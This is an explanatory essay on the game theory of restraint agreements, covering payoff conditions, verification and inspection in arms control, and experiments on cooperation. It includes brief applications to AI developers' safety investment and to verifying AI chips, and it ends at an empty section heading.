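# Cooperation on restraint when cheating gains little and can be checked

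## The claim and the games behind it

Rival states and companies sometimes agree to hold back from something each could do, such as testing a weapon, selling a harmful chemical or releasing a product before it is safe. No court or police force can compel states to keep such an agreement, so each has to consider what happens if it keeps its word and the others break theirs. Game theorists and scholars of international relations have long had a partial answer, which is that restraint is easier to agree on and lasts longer when a party would gain little by breaking the agreement and the others can detect the breach in time to respond.

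Suppose the two bakers in a village agree to stay shut on Sundays. A baker who breaks the deal gains one morning's sales, but the other will see the queue and can open the following Sunday, so the deal will probably hold. Now suppose they agree instead not to offer secret discounts to the village's only hotel. The hotel's business might be worth half a year's income, and the baker who loses it might not find out until the hotel has signed a long contract. This agreement is much less likely to hold, even though the bakers have just as much goodwill.

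The Sunday deal and the hotel deal differ in the gain from cheating and the ease of checking. The gain from cheating is how much a party adds to its payoff by cheating while the others comply. The ease of checking covers both the chance that the others discover a breach and the time they have left to act on it. This time, called the response window, ends when the others can no longer undo the cheater's advantage.

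### Two games

In the simplest model, two parties, A and B, each choose to comply or cheat. Game theorists label each party's four possible payoffs with letters. A party gets T (temptation) when it alone cheats, R (reward) when both comply, P (punishment) when both cheat, and S (the sucker's payoff) when it alone complies. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

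Prisoner's dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0):

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Stag hunt (T = 2, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0):

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A cheats** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform and serve longer sentences than if both had kept quiet. The payoffs in the table follow the same logic. If B complies, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. A therefore cheats, B reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3. Promising beforehand to comply does not help, because each would still do better by breaking the promise.

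The second table differs from the first only in T, which falls from 5 to 2. This lowers the gain from cheating, T minus R, from 2 to minus 1. In the story behind this game, which goes back to Rousseau, hunters can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats a little and the rest go hungry. A hunter who expects the others to stay has no reason to leave, but one who expects them to leave should go too, since a rabbit is better than nothing. So the parties can settle on mutual compliance or mutual cheating, depending on what each expects the other to do.

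A partial cut in T would not have been enough. At T = 3.5 the gain from cheating is only half a point, but the first table would still be a prisoner's dilemma and both parties would still cheat. The political scientist Kenneth Oye makes the general point in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) that only the order of the payoffs matters in a game played once. The size of the payoffs starts to matter when the game repeats.

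Repetition helps because the other side can retaliate. A party that cheats today still gets 5 instead of 3, but its partner can cheat tomorrow, and then both get 1 for as long as they keep cheating. If the cheater cares enough about those later rounds, it loses more than it gained. A smaller initial gain is outweighed by smaller later losses, and one can calculate exactly how likely detection must be to deter cheating for a gain of a given size.

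A well-known objection is that if both parties know which round is the last, both will cheat in it because neither has anything to fear. That removes the reason to comply in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Oye thinks this matters little between governments, which rarely know when their dealings will end. A more demanding condition is that each round must leave the next one much as it was. A small rise in a military budget meets this condition, but a surprise attack that could decide a war does not, because the victim may be unable to retaliate. Even in a repeated relationship, then, a party can face a decision with the same incentives as a one-off game.

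### Enemies with something in common

The theory came out of the Cold War, when the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out the basic idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They saw the essence of arms control in a common interest, and in "the possibility of reciprocation and cooperation even between potential enemies" over their armed forces. Its aims were to make war less likely, to limit its violence if it came and to cut the cost of preparing for it. This now sounds obvious, but the political scientist Robert Jervis recalled in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that most people in the 1950s thought of disarmament and military policy as separate or even opposed, and that speaking of common interests with the Soviet Union could look like softness on communism. Even hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate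 about some things, but it was surprising to claim that they had strong reasons to cooperate in military policy itself, where the conflict seemed sharpest.

Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay that first appeared in 1960, argued that the common interest does not depend on good faith, and that two sides might find it more easily if they admitted their distrust. In his view, an arms-control agreement holds because each side expects the other to abstain only as long as it abstains too. His example was the pause in nuclear testing that the United States and the Soviet Union were then observing without a treaty or inspections. He conceded that the Americans could not be sure the Soviets had kept to it, but thought they probably had, except perhaps for the tests that were easiest to disguise.

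Schelling also argued that deeper cuts can be harder to sustain, because an illicit weapon is worth more when both sides have fewer. Fifty hidden missiles add little to a force of two thousand, but could be decisive against a country that has scrapped all its own. The gain from cheating therefore depends on the terms of the agreement as well as the weapon.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, tied these ideas to the payoffs by asking how each one could make mutual restraint more likely. The security dilemma is that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Those states arm in response, and all can end up worse off even if none of them wanted to attack. On T, Jervis pointed out that the gain from exploiting a rival may be small because a lead in arms may not translate into territory or influence, or because the state may not much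 want what it could take. Austria and Britain after the Napoleonic Wars illustrate S. Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and could not wait, so it meddled in other states' affairs to feel safe.

Jervis also argues that states can judge a rival's intentions by its weapons if those needed for defence differ from those needed for attack. A peaceful state can then buy only defensive weapons, and its neighbours can conclude that it is peaceful. An aggressor has to build offensive weapons before it attacks, which usually takes time and is hard to hide, so other states have warning. An agreement to ban offensive weapons then becomes an obvious step.

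People have long disputed whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that it depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive. Jervis accepts that many cases have no answer but insists that some do. A fortress cannot be used to invade anyone, and most delegations at the interwar talks agreed that heavy tanks and large mobile guns were especially useful to an attacker. He could cite very few treaties based on the distinction. In one example, the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a smaller fleet than the United States, and the Americans left their Pacific islands unfortified. He thought such treaties were rare either because the distinction is hard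 to draw or because states do not always want their rivals to be secure.

### Seeing a breach and answering it

Oye's essay appeared seven years later and covered trade and money as well as arms. The first of its two relevant points is a warning that some apparent successes occur in what Oye calls Harmony, where each party would hold back whatever the others did. An agreement there doesn't have to overcome any temptation to cheat. Critics of arms control and environmental treaties have since stressed that easy agreements may be shallow.

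The second is a distinction between recognition and control. To answer cheating, a party must be able to tell that it has happened and then change its own behaviour in response. In treaties, collecting and judging the evidence is called verification, and the other parties' response to a breach is called enforcement. The journal *Daedalus* treated them as separate subjects in its special issue *Arms Control* (1960), with one article on inspection techniques by Bernard Feld and another on adjudication and enforcement by Louis Sohn.

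Parties that can detect cheating may still fail to punish it. Oye notes that governments often find it easier to win support at home for a fixed policy than for one that shifts with a rival's conduct. Arms makers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon even when the other side has cancelled its own. Enforcement is harder still when there are many parties. Retaliation between two parties falls only on the cheater, but if one of twenty parties responds to a single cheat by abandoning restraint, it also harms the eighteen that complied and may start a general collapse. Verification itself can also fail, especially when the parties never agreed on what counts as a breach. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, held quite different views of what détente, their easing of tensions in the 1970s, required of them.

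Splitting a bargain into instalments reduces the gain from cheating and makes cheating easier to detect. Oye's example is a sale of a billion barrels of oil for thirty billion dollars. In a single exchange, whoever moves second could take the oil or the money and give nothing in return. If the sale is split into a series of deliveries and payments, neither side can steal much at any one step, and each sees whether the other has performed before it continues.

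### Five factors, and where the claim fits

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, applied this reasoning to competition between AI developers in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In their terms, a company complies if it keeps investing an acceptable amount in safety and cheats if it invests less in order to move faster. They list five factors that make compliance more attractive, each corresponding to one of the four payoffs or to a belief about the other party.

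| Factor | What changes | Example from AI development |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A higher probability (p) that the other complies | A company is open about its intentions and actions |
| Shared upside | A higher R | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | A higher S, so that complying alone costs less | Customers pay more for a safe product even if a rival sells an unsafe one |
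| Low advantage | A lower T | Regulators fine a company that neglects safety |
| Shared downside | A lower P | Courts hold every careless company liable for harm |

The factors come from a single comparison. A party should comply when the payoff it expects from complying, pR + (1 − p)S, exceeds the payoff it expects from cheating, pT + (1 − p)P. Rearranged, the condition is:

p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S) < 0

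The first bracket is the gain from cheating. The second, P minus S, is a party's exposure, the extra loss it suffers by complying instead of cheating when the other cheats. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the left-hand side is 2p + (1 − p), which is positive for every value of p. No amount of trust is enough, because even a party certain that the other will comply gains 2 by cheating. In the stag hunt, the condition holds when p is above one half. If T were 2.9 instead of 2, each party would need to be about 91 per cent sure that the other would comply. If T stayed at 2 and S rose from 0 to 0.5, p would only need to be above one third.

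"Low advantage" is the first half of the claim about restraint, since a lower T means a smaller gain from cheating. The second half, ease of checking, has no row of its own but affects two of the rows. A party that can see its rival complying has better grounds to trust it. Checking also reduces the long-run gain from cheating, because a party can retaliate only against a breach it has noticed. Askell and colleagues observe that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt, because the prospect of reciprocity raises the value of complying together and the threat of retaliation lowers the value of betrayal.

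They acknowledge that the model leaves out a lot. Companies can invest more or less in safety, and some may fall short without meaning to. An agreement may also be too vague for anyone to say whether a company has broken it, in which case more inspection will not settle the matter.

### Small for whom?

"Cheating would not matter much" can mean that the cheater gains little or that the victim loses little, and one can be true without the other. In the stag hunt table, a party that cheats alone scores 1 point less than if it had complied, so it has no temptation to cheat, but its partner drops from 3 to 0. Jervis gives the example of a hunter who will starve without a meal today. He may leave for the rabbit even though he prefers venison and trusts his companions, because he would die if he were wrong about them. Agreements of this kind fail through fear, so they need reassurance or some protection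 for whoever is let down.

Conversely, a cheat may gain a great deal from a victim that can bear the loss. Jervis mentions the American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, who thought their country had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. A party in that position can wait and see, even if it expects some cheating.

Some measures of temptation combine the cheater's gain with the victim's loss. Oye's measure, T minus S, is the sum of the cheater's gain (T minus R) and the victim's loss (R minus S). In the prisoner's dilemma above, the gain is 2 and the loss is 3, so the measure is 5. If that total fell, we could not tell from it whether cheating had become less tempting or less harmful. In practice, a single step often makes cheating both less tempting and less harmful. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both countries would be safer if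 the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened shelters, which would leave the Soviets less vulnerable and the Americans with less to gain by striking first.

The value of an activity is also distinct from the gain from cheating on an agreement to give it up. A commuter may value driving highly and still gain little by ignoring a car-free day if the train is just as fast. When everyone at a concert stands, nobody sees any better than if everyone sat, but one person who stands in a seated crowd gets an excellent view. Schelling saw possible savings for both superpowers in giving up military efforts that cancel out when both sides make them. But such an effort can still greatly benefit a side that makes it alone, so its uselessness to the pair doesn't show how tempting it will be to cheat.

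## How small the gain and how good the checking must be

Suppose two parties choose each year whether to comply with an agreement or cheat. Each complies until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then cheats every year. Few governments are that unforgiving, but the assumption simplifies the arithmetic, because a party only has to compare a future in which the agreement lasts with one in which it ends once cheating is discovered.

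Parties value later payoffs less than present ones. The discount factor, δ (delta), is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a party gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 next year is worth 2.7 now, and a payoff of 3 every year, starting now, is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30.

### Three conditions for compliance

If checking is perfect, the other party always discovers cheating by the end of the year in which it happens. A party that complies gets R every year, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. A party that cheats gets T this year and P in every later year, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). It has no reason to cheat when

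R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Discovery may take longer than a year. If it takes k years, the cheater gets T in each of them and P afterwards, which is worth [T(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏP]/(1 − δ) today. The same steps then lead to

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The right-hand side has not changed, but δᵏ shrinks as k grows, so slow discovery has the same effect as impatience.

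Discovery may also be a matter of luck. Let q be the probability that the other party discovers cheating in a given year. A year's cheating brings an extra T − R. With probability q it also costs the cheater the difference between R and P in every later year, which is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Cheating doesn't pay when the gain is no larger than q times that loss, or

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/[δ(R − P)]

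The threshold is the same whether a party plans to cheat once or to continue until the other catches it, because each further year of cheating is the same bet. In a stag hunt, where T is no higher than R, all three conditions hold without any checking.

The table works through an example with R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9.

| T | Gain from cheating (T − R) | Lowest sufficient chance of detection per year | Longest tolerable delay before discovery |
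|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.1% | 22 years |
| 5 | 2 | 11% | 6 years |
| 10 | 7 | 39% | 2 years |
| 21 | 18 | 100% | 1 year |
| 30 | 27 | No checking suffices | No delay is short enough |

A small gain and good checking can therefore substitute for each other. In this example, each extra point of gain raises the required chance of detection by about 5.6 percentage points, so a treaty that halves the gain needs only half the chance of detection. If the agreement were worth twice as much (R − P doubled) and the gain stayed the same, half the chance of detection would also be enough, because a cheat would have twice as much to lose. Less patient parties need much better checking. A party with δ = 0.5 would need a 10 per cent chance of detection at T = 3.2, and certain detection at T = 5.

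At T = 30 a cheat gains 27 at once. Losing 2 points a year from next year onwards is equivalent to losing only 18 today, so even certain discovery would not deter cheating. The whole gain arrives before anyone can respond. If the 27 points built up evenly over the year, and the other party could check and respond every month, a 12 per cent chance of detection each month would be enough to deter it. Each month's cheating would then risk the whole future of the agreement for a twelfth of the gain. More frequent checks can make an agreement hold in this way whenever the gain builds up slowly.

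### What exposure adds

None of these conditions includes the payoff S. They cover the temptation to cheat on a partner known to be complying, but not the fear that the partner is already cheating.

To include that fear, suppose a party believes that the other will comply with probability p and will otherwise cheat from the start. Checking is prompt, so a betrayed party suffers S for one year and then cheats too. If the other complies, complying beats cheating by (R − δP)/(1 − δ) − T, which is the long-run value of keeping the agreement minus the value of breaking it. If the other cheats, complying costs P − S, the party's exposure. Complying pays only if

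p ≥ (P − S)/[(P − S) + (R − δP)/(1 − δ) − T]

With T = 3.2 and S = 0, a party needs to be only about 5 per cent sure that the other will comply. If S is −20, for example because a betrayed party might lose a war, it needs to be about 54 per cent sure. With the same S and T = 5, the figure would be 57 per cent. Cutting the gain from cheating by nine-tenths therefore lowers the trust required by only three percentage points, which will do little to reassure a party that could be badly hurt.

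Faster checking helps such a party much more. Checking that is easily fast enough to deter cheating can still be far too slow for the potential victim. At T = 3.2, cheating is deterred even if discovery takes 22 years. But if discovery takes just six years, a betrayed party suffers S six times before it finds out, and it would need to be 33 per cent sure of the other's compliance at S = 0 and 91 per cent sure at S = −20.

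### False alarms

So far, only cheating has set off the alarm. Suppose that each year there is also a 5 per cent chance that the evidence wrongly points to a party that has complied. If the other party responds as before, the agreement will last only about twenty years on average, even if nobody cheats. A party then has less to lose by cheating, because it may lose the agreement anyway. At T = 5, the chance that cheating sets off the alarm has to rise from 11 per cent to about 21 per cent.

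A party could respond more mildly to a doubtful alarm, by asking for an explanation or by suspending its own compliance for a year instead of for good. This protects the agreement from honest mistakes, but it also reduces the penalty for real cheating. Someone must judge whether a case is a mistake or cheating. *Verification*, a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes this judgement as far more subjective than collecting the evidence, and as inseparable from the political mood at the time. Governments may also use doubts about checking as a pretext for opposing a ban. SIPRI notes a suspicion that this lay behind some claims that a ban would be impossible to verify, though it finds genuine worries about verification in most arms-control proposals.

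### Choosing when to look

Treating q as a fixed number also ignores that someone must decide when to inspect, and that inspections cost money. Game theorists study this decision in inspection games, where one side chooses whether to break a rule and the other chooses whether to inspect.

Suppose a railway ticket costs 2, the fine for travelling without one is 40, and each check costs the railway 1. If the railway never checked, nobody would buy a ticket. If everybody bought one, the railway would stop checking, because the checks would only lose money. The situation is stable only if both sides are somewhat unpredictable. When the railway checks 5 per cent of passengers, an evader pays an average of 2 in fines per trip, the same as the price of a ticket, so passengers have no reason to prefer buying or evading. The railway breaks even on its checks when one passenger in forty evades.

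Halving the ticket price halves the gain from cheating, so the railway needs to check only half as many passengers. One in forty still evades, because that share depends on the cost of a check and the size of the fine.

This result depends on the railway deciding each day whether checks are worth the money. If it could commit to checking 6 per cent of passengers whatever it expected to find, nobody would gain by evading the fare. States can get much the same effect by setting up a permanent inspectorate with its own budget and a duty to keep looking even in years when cheating seems unlikely.

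Inspectors also do better if nobody can predict where they will look. Wiesner (1960), writing shortly before he became President Kennedy's science adviser, took up a plan by Louis Sohn under which inspectors would at first search only an unpredictable part of a country, then search more of it as disarmament went on. Wiesner thought the search needed only a high chance of finding at least one, or a few, hidden missiles if a substantial number existed. If inspectors had a 5 per cent chance of finding any particular missile, they would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one of fifty.

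### After detection

All this assumes that discovery has consequences. Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation who later headed the American arms-control agency, thought that his contemporaries were neglecting this half of the problem. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection would deter a government only if it feared that the consequences would outweigh its gains. He developed the point in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", arguing that a government might expect to discourage the other side's response, get round it or put up with it.

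Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, reviews the responses to a detected violation that Iklé considered. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would be hard to keep up, since the injured country might care more about its long-term policies than about a past violation. He distinguished restorative military measures, which return the military situation to what it would have been without the agreement, from punitive ones, which go further.

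The formulas above assume a restorative response, in which both parties go back to P. Iklé pointed out that a cheat that escapes detection then comes out ahead, while one that gets caught is no worse off than if it had never signed: "heads you lose, tails we're even". Returning to P deters a party that values the agreement, but not one that joined in order to cheat. A punitive response leaves the cheat with less than P. At T = 30, even certain detection is not enough if the parties return to P, but it would be just enough if the response left the cheat with 0 a year instead of 1.

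However, punishment also harms the party that imposes it. Iklé wrote of a "double sacrifice", in which the injured country pays more for its own defence and also risks a fiercer arms race. The country may not follow through, and the doubt grows with the number of parties. The folk theorems of game theory show that if parties are patient enough, threats of retaliation can sustain cooperation among any number of them. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, objects that these theorems leave out the chance to renegotiate. After a breach the other parties can meet, and if punishing the cheat would hurt them as a group, they may agree to overlook the breach.

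In a simple version of Barrett's model, complying costs a country 5.5 and brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. A country that cheats saves 5.5 and loses 1, so it gains 4.5 however many other countries there are. If one of six countries cheats, the other five can punish it by no longer complying. They lose nothing as a group, because each act of compliance costs 5.5 and brings the five of them only 5. With twenty countries, each act of compliance brings the other nineteen a total of 19, so they would lose far more than they saved by stopping, and the cheat knows it. The threat that deters cheating among six countries is therefore not credible among twenty, even though cheating is no more tempting and no harder to detect.

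The parties may also disagree about whether a breach has happened. Roberts writes that by 2001 many American allies no longer trusted the United States to confirm and share evidence of violations. He adds that they may have found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in the penalties.

### How much checking is enough?

Wiesner used the trade-off between gain and checking to plan disarmament in stages. He began with a world in which both superpowers kept missiles in concrete shelters, so that neither could destroy the other's force in a surprise attack. He estimated that an attacker would need 1,000 missiles, typically landing within a mile of their targets, to have a 90 per cent chance of reducing a force of 200 to ten. Inspectors could notice a secret build-up of that size without much effort.

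It would take a much smaller hidden arsenal to threaten a force of 20. Wiesner concluded that each level of inspection has a smallest safe force, which shrinks as inspection improves. Later writers graphed this relation as the Wiesner curve. Countries could begin with modest inspection and modest cuts, then increase both as they came to trust the inspectors. This addressed both the Soviet fear of widespread inspection while weapons remained and the Western fear of hidden Soviet weapons. For the opening phase, Wiesner suggested between 100 and 400 large nuclear weapons on each side. He wanted to keep some weapons until confidence was high, because nobody could tell how much nuclear material the two countries had already made. Physical evidence of past production left an uncertainty equal to between 50 and 500 large bombs.

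How fast the checking must be also depends on the agreement. At a conference in Geneva in 1958, Western delegates proposed a network of observers to warn of surprise attacks, but no limits on weapons. Since a missile reaches its target within minutes, the network would have needed constant observation at many sites and extremely fast, reliable communications. Wiesner therefore thought it would be very expensive for the little security it offered. Inspectors who count missiles under an agreed limit can work far more slowly, because the other side has days, weeks or months to respond to what they find.

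American officials later used similar reasoning to set their standard of verification. They asked whether they could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it. Under this standard, a small breach can go unnoticed without making the treaty unsafe. Roberts explains that the standard separates cheating that threatens a country's security from cheating that only casts doubt on the other government's honesty.

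The standard leaves much to judgement, especially among many parties, because the same violation can threaten some of them but not others. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's breach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian states cared just as little about Iraq's weapons. When a violation threatens only a few parties, too few may join together to enforce the treaty.

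### When inspection gives too much away

The argument so far suggests that states could rescue almost any agreement by allowing more inspection, provided someone acts on the results. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why they so often refuse. In their model, state A watches state B, which may try to arm. The two also have a dispute to settle, and A can offer B better terms in return for restraint. Coe and Vaynman first ask whether the pair could make a deal without inspectors, relying only on A's spies, satellites and other intelligence. In the notation used here, they can if

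δ[λ + q(1 − λ)]D ≥ δλG − c

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. In each period, an effort to arm succeeds with probability λ (lambda). If it succeeds, B is better off by G than if A had caught and punished B. B discounts this benefit by δ because it comes one period later. The effort lowers B's payoff by c.

The left-hand side is what B can expect to lose. D is the deal's surplus, which is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. It is also the most that A can offer B as a reward for complying, because A would be better off without a deal than offering more. B loses the reward if its effort succeeds, since the model assumes that A then learns of the new weapons at once. B also loses the reward if the effort fails and A still detects it, which happens with probability q(1 − λ).

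Suppose the disputed issues are worth 10 in total, with D = 1.5, G = 6, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. If B has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, A has to detect at least 25 per cent of B's failed efforts. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, A has to detect at least 66 per cent. A country with an advanced nuclear industry is therefore harder to hold to a ban on nuclear weapons than a beginner, because its secret programme could succeed sooner. Coe and Vaynman add that a deal without inspectors works better for warships than for cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are large and look different from civilian ships.

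B can let inspectors in to raise q if A's own intelligence is too weak. If the inspectors learn nothing except whether B is complying, a deal is always possible, however great the temptation. This result differs from the case of T = 30 because Coe and Vaynman assume periods so short that B can make little progress before A finds out. If A spots cheating at once, both states are in the same military position as they would have been without a deal. Neither runs a risk by making one, and both save the cost of an arms race.

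In practice inspectors may also learn other things, such as how a base is defended or how few shells are in its stores, and A may be able to use this in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. A deal with inspectors works only if B still has no wish to cheat in secret and the two states' best alternatives together are worth no more than the deal. A's alternative is to exploit what it has learned, and B's is to throw the inspectors out and start arming. If these alternatives are worth more than the deal, no division of the benefits will keep both states in it.

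Inspection must therefore reveal enough for A to trust B, but not so much that B is no longer safe from A. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. More intrusive inspection can then destroy the deal by giving A a reason to abandon it. B expects this and refuses, so A cannot tell whether B is arming, and the refusal itself is poor evidence that it is. Coe and Vaynman prove in their model that without a deal B would keep inspectors out even if everyone knew it was arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict. They find the same trade-off in the disputes over Iraq's weapons before 2003, in talks between the world wars and in the Cold War.

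The severity of the trade-off depends on the activity and the country. Plants that produce material for nuclear bombs are large and few, and they work slowly. Turning the material into a bomb is a smaller job. A state could do it quickly at one of many military bases and disguise it as tests of conventional explosives. To detect this, inspectors would have to visit far more places that hold other secrets. Inspection is also riskier for a secretive government than for one whose press already reports on its army and economy.

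Coe and Vaynman suggest that states could ease the problem by having a third party carry out the inspections and report only whether a country has complied. But both sides would have to trust the third party, and the CIA reportedly got agents into the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. Better satellites and sensors can also make some inspections unnecessary. Negotiators still face this problem. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a workshop run by VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, in which 25 participants from nuclear and non-nuclear states simulated talks on how to verify warheads themselves. One aim was to help negotiators balance confidence in the checks against worries about intrusion.

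### Technology with two uses

Almost every military technology also has civilian uses, which can make cheating hard to recognise even during an inspection. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that two features of a technology largely determine how serious this problem is. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which depends on the size and shape of the equipment, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, because inspecting a widely used technology shows inspectors many things that the agreement does not cover.

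Vaynman and Volpe graded 24 technologies on both features and studied 29 episodes, since some technologies changed over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Few obstacles to agreement (2 episodes, including long-range rockets since 1970) | Inspection is risky, but states can often manage with their own intelligence or limited visits (16 episodes, including warships and aircraft) |
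| **Military use hard to recognise** | States need close inspection and can often accept it (6 episodes, including nuclear technology) | A "dead zone", where inspection is both necessary and dangerous (5 episodes, including cyber weapons and drones) |

Long-range rockets show how a technology can move from one group to another. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme as for its nuclear missiles. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the two were mostly distinct. Missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman had credited better satellites with this change.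 Vaynman and Volpe accept that satellites helped, but point out that the rockets had also become easier to tell apart.

The same nuclear plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so outsiders can't tell which it is making without going in. But nuclear plants tend to stand apart from the rest of the armed forces and the economy, so an inspector in one learns little about tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections would let the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, which gave the Soviets less reason to attack.

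The dead zone contains only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe regard as flawed because of its verification problems. Their evidence is thinner elsewhere. The most favourable group has only two episodes, both from the missile and space age. Of the six technologies that were hard to recognise but had few uses, three produced no agreement, and in two of those cases the parties had other reasons not to want one. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that everything else is equal, so their grades do not measure whether two governments want a deal.

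Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone. Military and civilian systems would look alike from outside, and inspectors who could examine the code might learn about many other weapons and products. They therefore suggest agreements on how states behave, such as what they do with a system, rather than on what they possess. But other states could then respond only after the damage had occurred.

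This forecast goes beyond the cases they studied. Their 24 technologies are all weapons or weapon platforms, and they left out both components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reaches a more hopeful conclusion because it considers the hardware. Some AI development needs thousands of highly specialised chips, which inspectors could check instead of the software. The paper compares this task with three kinds of nuclear agreement and concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no greater than those nuclear inspectors have overcome. The preparation includes affordable ways to check chips without exposing what their owners use them for, and an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could quickly extend.

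## Experiments that vary the gain from cheating and the monitoring

The formulas for compliance assume that parties care only about their own payoffs and can work out which choice is in their interest. Psychologists and economists test how closely people match these assumptions by paying volunteers to play prisoner's dilemmas and varying the payoffs, the chance of another round or what each player can see. They usually report the cooperation rate, the share of choices in which players comply.

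In 1965 Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah reduced a game's payoffs to a single index, (R − P)/(T − S). The numerator is what each party gains if both comply instead of both cheating, and the denominator adds to this the gain from cheating (T − R) and the exposure (P − S). In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the index is 0.4. Cutting T to 3.2 raises it to about 0.63. Grinberg and Hristova report that the index varies between 0.1 and 0.9 and that players cooperate more often when it is higher.

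An extra point of temptation lowers the index as much as an extra point of exposure. A game with T = 4 and S = −1 also scores 0.4, although it has half the gain from cheating and twice the exposure. We therefore can't use the index to tell whether people cheat out of greed or fear.

### Greed or fear

Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, tried to separate the effects of temptation and risk by pooling 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. She measured temptation as the gain from cheating divided by T, and risk as the exposure divided by P. Risk best explained why people cooperated more in some one-shot games than in others, while temptation best explained the differences among games with a fixed number of rounds.

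Mengel illustrated the one-shot result on an LSE blog with the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two finalists each choose to split or steal a jackpot. A finalist who steals from a splitter takes everything, so the gain from cheating is large. But a finalist whose opponent steals gets nothing either way, so the exposure from splitting is zero, and finalists split surprisingly often. Mengel concluded that policymakers would do better to protect people who cooperate than to make cheating less tempting.

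That advice may not hold for ordinary prisoner's dilemmas. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the 73 one-shot games in Mengel's data, keeping only the 36 that were strict prisoner's dilemmas and in which the pair earned most in total when both complied. Among these, neither risk nor temptation had a clear effect, though 36 games are too few to rule out an effect. People cooperated more when complying together was worth more relative to cheating together.

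Gächter and colleagues then ran their own experiments with eight games. R was always 500, T was 600 or 800, and P was 200 or 400. They set S so that the exposure was either 55 or 90 per cent of P. Two groups, 162 students in Nottingham and 160 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, played all eight games without learning the results until the end. Another 1,609 online workers played one game each. The table gives average cooperation rates before and after each change.

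| Change | Students, eight games | Online workers, eight games | Online workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating (T − R) rises from 100 to 300 | 41% → 33% | 54% → 44% | 56% → 55% |
| Exposure rises from 55% to 90% of P | 38% → 36% | 50% → 48% | 56% → 55% |
| Value of complying together (R − P) falls from 300 to 100 | 42% → 32% | 52% → 46% | 59% → 52% |

A bigger gain from cheating reduced cooperation among people who saw all eight games, but had no effect on those who saw only one. Perhaps people notice how tempting a payoff is only when they can compare it with others. The value of complying together affected cooperation in every group. Doubling P also doubled the exposure in points, which could have caused some of this effect. But cooperation still fell by 2.5 to 8.5 points in all three groups between games with nearly the same exposure (180 and 220).

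These results have only a limited bearing on the formulas, which are about deterrence and so depend on future rounds. Under the formulas, nobody should cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but between 28 and 64 per cent of participants did, depending on the game and the group. Many participants must therefore have cared about something besides their own earnings.

### When there may be another round

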